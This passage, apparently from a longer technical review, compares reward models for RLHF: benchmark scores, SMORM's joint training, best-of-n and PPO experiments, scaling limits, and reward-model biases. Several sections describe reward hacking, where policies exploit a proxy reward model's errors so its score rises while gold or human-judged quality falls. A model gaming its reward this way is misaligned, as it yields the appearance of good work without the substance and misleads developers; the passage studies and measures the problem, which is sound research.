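| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 86.5 | −4.2 |
| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 | 11.9 |
| Overall | 72.8 | 76.1 | 3.3 |

The overall gain of 3.3 points is modest, at about twice its standard error. The larger model is better at mathematics and factual questions, where it can use more knowledge, but worse at staying on topic. Each model is the best of several runs, so their training settings may differ. A small model could make up 3 points through better data or a better loss function and still have less knowledge than the large one.

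### A test of the loss alone

A fair test would build reward models from two sizes of the same language model, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 70B Instruct. The reward models would train on the same attribute ratings and preference pairs, and combine their scores in the same way. Developers would put the same effort into tuning each one and choose the final version using data separate from the benchmark.

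Models of the same size would then differ only in how they used the ratings and preferences. One would learn from both together, as in SMORM. Another would learn from ratings first and then preferences, as in NVIDIA's best model. A third would learn its attribute scores from ratings alone and use preferences only to train a gating network. Comparing the three would measure the effect of joint training, because none would have extra data.

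A fair comparison trains both model sizes with every method, because a better method may help large models too. Suppose that training in stages gives 85 points at 8 billion parameters and 90 at 70 billion, while joint training gives 90 and 94. The small jointly trained model would match the large model trained in stages, but a developer who could run the large model would still gain 4 points by training it jointly too. A better method can replace size only if it makes the gap between the two sizes much smaller, and in this example the gap only falls from 5 points to 4.

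Each combination would also need several training runs and scores on several of the newer benchmarks. If the models' errors are independent, confirming a 0.25-point lead at two standard errors would take about 55 times as many questions as RewardBench has. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number, but RewardBench would still be far too small.

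## Do better scores produce better-trained language models?

Higher accuracy is useful mainly if it leads to better policies. Testing whether it does requires a measure of quality other than the reward model in use. Human judgement is the best measure, but it is expensive, so most experiments use a gold reward model.

### Watching for reward hacking

In the usual experiment, researchers optimise a policy against the reward model under test, known as the proxy. They then score the policy's answers with both the proxy and a gold reward model not used in the optimisation. The proxy score nearly always rises. If the gold score rises too, the answers are probably improving, but if it falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

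Researchers plot both scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. For best-of-n, a formula gives this distance:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of n answers multiplies that answer's probability by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, which is log n + (n − 1) · average(log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so for n = 16 the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83. If no scores tie, the divergence is the same for every reward model, which makes the models easy to compare.

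### SMORM against four alternatives

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of experiment to test SMORM, which trains a single-score head and an attribute head on one backbone. They optimised a Gemma 2B policy with best-of-n, for n up to 405 (a distance of 5.0), and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the prompts.

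In one setting, the proxies learned from 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, so their training data resembled the policy's prompts. In the other, they learned from the 80,000 Skywork pairs. SMORM also learned from HelpSteer2's ratings in both settings.

The four alternatives were a plain Bradley–Terry model, ODIN, GRM, and the averaged scores of two separately trained models, one single-score and one multi-objective. ODIN has separate heads for quality and length, both trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that developers can leave length out of the reward. GRM has a text-generation loss that is meant to preserve what the backbone learned as a language model.

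The table describes the gold scores when the proxies used Gemma 2B as their backbone. A dash means that no result is reported.

| Proxy | Similar data: PPO | Similar data: best-of-n | Different data: PPO | Different data: best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | rises, then falls | falls | ends low | rises |
| GRM | rises, then falls | rises, then levels off | rises | falls |
| ODIN | – | – | falls | rises slightly |
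| Two separate models | – | – | rises | rises |
| SMORM | rises | rises | rises most | rises most |

SMORM is the only proxy whose gold score rose in all four experiments. It did better than the two separate models, which is the most informative comparison because they learned from the same kinds of label. This result supports joint training more directly than the benchmark results do.

SMORM's single score worked about as well alone as both heads did together, so any benefit from the ratings seems to come through the shared backbone. Developers may not need the attribute scores during policy training.

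The results for GRM and ODIN are harder to interpret. With different data, GRM's gold score rose under PPO and fell under best-of-n, while ODIN's did the opposite. Each curve appears to come from a single run, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

A larger backbone also reduced reward hacking. When the proxies used Mistral 7B and the Skywork pairs, neither the plain model nor GRM showed clear signs of it, although SMORM still led. The Skywork setting was meant to be harder, but it also provided four times as many pairs.

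### Win rates and their limits

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts.

| Training data | Opponent's reward model | SMORM wins | Ties | SMORM loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | plain Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 0.5% | 23.8% |
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | GRM | 69.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | plain Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
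| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | GRM | 65.7% | 0.7% | 33.6% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain these leads. However, GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers.

The results also may not generalise beyond the small, 2-billion-parameter policy used in the experiments, since larger policies may exploit different weaknesses in a reward model. The gold model has the same Mistral backbone as the Mistral proxies and is no larger than them, so it may share their errors and fail to detect a policy that exploits them.

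The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes reward hacking easier to observe. Such a penalty might prevent some of the damage from reward hacking even with a plain reward model, so SMORM's advantage could be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training against the plain model raised only the ratings for complexity and verbosity, while training against SMORM raised the ratings for all five attributes. But these ratings came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares a backbone with the single score that the policy was trained to raise, so an error in the backbone could inflate both. Human ratings, or a separate multi-objective reward model, would be a better check.

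### How much true reward more data can buy

The September 2026 study *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons. Its theory treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain in gold score then has an upper limit:

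gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the distance from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of known answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies even to a perfect reward model. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only about 2pM of those are relevant. The gain from choosing the best relevant answer grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

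If p is 0.01, then with 600 comparisons log(1 + 2pM) is 2.6, which is the distance that best-of-34 sampling moves the policy. The gain can't exceed 2.3σ, however much further the policy moves. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit rises to 4.2σ, which is less than double.

To test this, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label pairs of answers. They trained single-score proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

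For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3 and 57.1 percent. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

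The theory also leaves out generalisation to new prompts, which a real reward model needs. It assumes that answers are independent, so comparing two of them provides no information about any other. In the experiment, more comparisons also meant more prompts, from 2 at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest. Some of the improvement probably came from this variety.

The law has no term for the size of the reward model. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each proxy and used the three sizes to check that the curve's shape stayed the same. The study therefore doesn't show how much data would make up for a smaller backbone. The researchers also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. Besides best-of-n, they used only a mathematical reweighting of existing answers that imitates the ideal result of such training.

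### When benchmark leaders train worse policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks predict training results, using human votes to measure quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and they paired the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They then trained Llama on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without reinforcement learning.

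Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies and three untrained models, without knowing which was which. The table adds RewardBench scores where available. Most come from Zhang and colleagues, the Skywork scores come from the Skywork team, and the InternLM2 7B score comes from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026).

| Reward model | Size | RewardBench | Policy's Arena score |
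|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | – | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | – | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 89.4 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| None (original policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| First Skywork | 8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| First Skywork | 27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 92.0 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and human votes among these top models. The correlation is about −0.8 for the seven models with scores in the table. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost −1, and weaker reward models might show the opposite trend. Still, a higher RewardBench score was not a good reason to choose one of these seven over another.

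The best policy leads the original by 38 points, which means winning about 55 percent of votes between the two. Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the four policies that scored below the original are too close to it to show that training did harm, but they gained nothing measurable. One of the four was trained with NVIDIA's multi-objective reward model, which has 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM, which also scores several attributes but has only 8 billion parameters, produced a modest gain.

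Accuracy on human votes, one half of PPE, predicted the results much better. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. However, these votes came from the same platform as the final test, as did 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, so the measure may predict results less well for other users and tasks.

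ArmoRM's benchmark lead over FsfairX, the single-score model that supplied its backbone, didn't carry over to policy training either. Wang and colleagues, who developed the diffusion reward model, used PPO and about 63,000 prompts to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of three reward models. GPT-4.1 graded the resulting policies on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests.

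| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Policy on MT-Bench | Policy on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 71.5 | 1.0 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 73.6 | 1.3 |
| Diffusion | 65.6 | 74.8 | 2.0 |

All three reward models improved the policy by at least 12 points on MT-Bench, and the differences between them are small by comparison. Each result comes from a single run without error bars, and the Arena-Hard scores are too close to zero to be very informative. However, the three models rank in the same order as they do by average score on the newer benchmarks.

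Attribute ratings as such weren't the problem, because the diffusion model learned from the same ones as ArmoRM and its policy scored highest.

Judges with similar benchmark scores can even have opposite effects in training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which did about equally well on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. With RRM-32B, the policy's reward also rose steadily, but its results on general questions, science, code and instruction following fell sharply.

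### Small and large reward models in training

In the Chatbot Arena experiment, reward model size made little difference within the Athene series. The policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 7 points higher than the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter model, so it would be expected to win about 51 percent of votes between the two.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a larger effect in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored higher on ArenaHard when trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one, even after a correction for style. The smaller reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while the larger one kept their length much more stable. The larger reward model also raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by about 3 percent, but made almost no difference on code.

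The training methods may explain why the two findings differ. In the DPO experiment, each reward model scored a fixed set of answers written by the original policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers and can drift towards ones the reward model overrates. A small reward model with a good benchmark score may therefore be adequate for labelling pairs or best-of-n with a small n, but less reliable over a long reinforcement learning run. The SMORM paper doesn't compare its 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one in policy training.

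### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025) show that this distance affects how fast a policy learns. They measure it by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers the policy tends to give to a prompt.

If the policy's answers to a prompt all get nearly the same score, training changes the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to increase either the true reward or the reward model's score by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3.

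Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Model P ranks all three pairs correctly, while Q gets one wrong. But Q's variance is about 3,000 times as high, so the minimum training time is about 14 times longer with P. A policy trained with Q soon moves away from answer 1, although it eventually settles on answer 2 instead of the slightly better answer 3. Training with Q therefore produces a better policy in a short run, but P is better for a very long one.

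Developers can fix this example by multiplying P's scores by a constant, and Razin and colleagues rescale scores in their experiments. But rescaling doesn't help when most of a reward model's score range covers answers that the policy never gives. A reward model that scores nonsense far below fluent text, but scores fluent answers almost the same, could train a weak policy well and a strong one very slowly. No benchmark that tests reward models without a policy can detect this problem.

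The proof that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with an inaccurate one uses a simplified policy that adjusts the probability of each whole answer separately. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some experiments, training on a proxy reward with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

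The same reasoning suggests a problem with averaging scores for conflicting attributes, because the average varies less. If two attribute scores each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, their average has a variance of 0.95. If the correlation is −0.5, the variance falls to 0.25. A multi-objective reward model could therefore score each attribute accurately and still give the policy a weak signal.

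Ranking errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some have no effect on training or even help it, and proposes accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm. These measures usually predicted the quality of trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

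### Biases that benchmarks miss

A policy can also pick up social biases from its reward model, and a high benchmark score doesn't rule those biases out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their results on tests of safety, morality and stereotypes. Some of the models were ordinary reward models, and others were language models trained with DPO, which can also score answers.

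| Test | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choosing safe, moral and ethical answers | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 (not significant) |

Higher-scoring models were better at recognising acceptable answers, but no better at avoiding gender stereotypes. The correlations for race and religion may be due more to the backbones than to reward modelling, because both disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same family.

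ArmoRM's measured gender bias depends heavily on the test. On WinoGender, which changes only the pronouns in a sentence, it favoured the female version in 51 percent of comparisons, nearly an even split. On StereoSet, which contrasts stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones, it chose the gender stereotype about two thirds of the time, more often than any of the other four models the researchers studied closely. Its 19 attributes include safety and honesty but nothing specific to stereotypes, so a developer couldn't correct this bias just by reweighting them.

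Avoiding stereotypes can also have drawbacks. InternLM2 7B had the strongest preference for anti-stereotypical sentences of the five reward models, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. This could make it a poor choice for best-of-n, although the preference for irrelevant sentences reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. The same reward model produced one of the better policies in the Chatbot Arena experiment. Ghazaryan and Dönmez trained no policies, so it isn't known how much of these biases a policy would learn.
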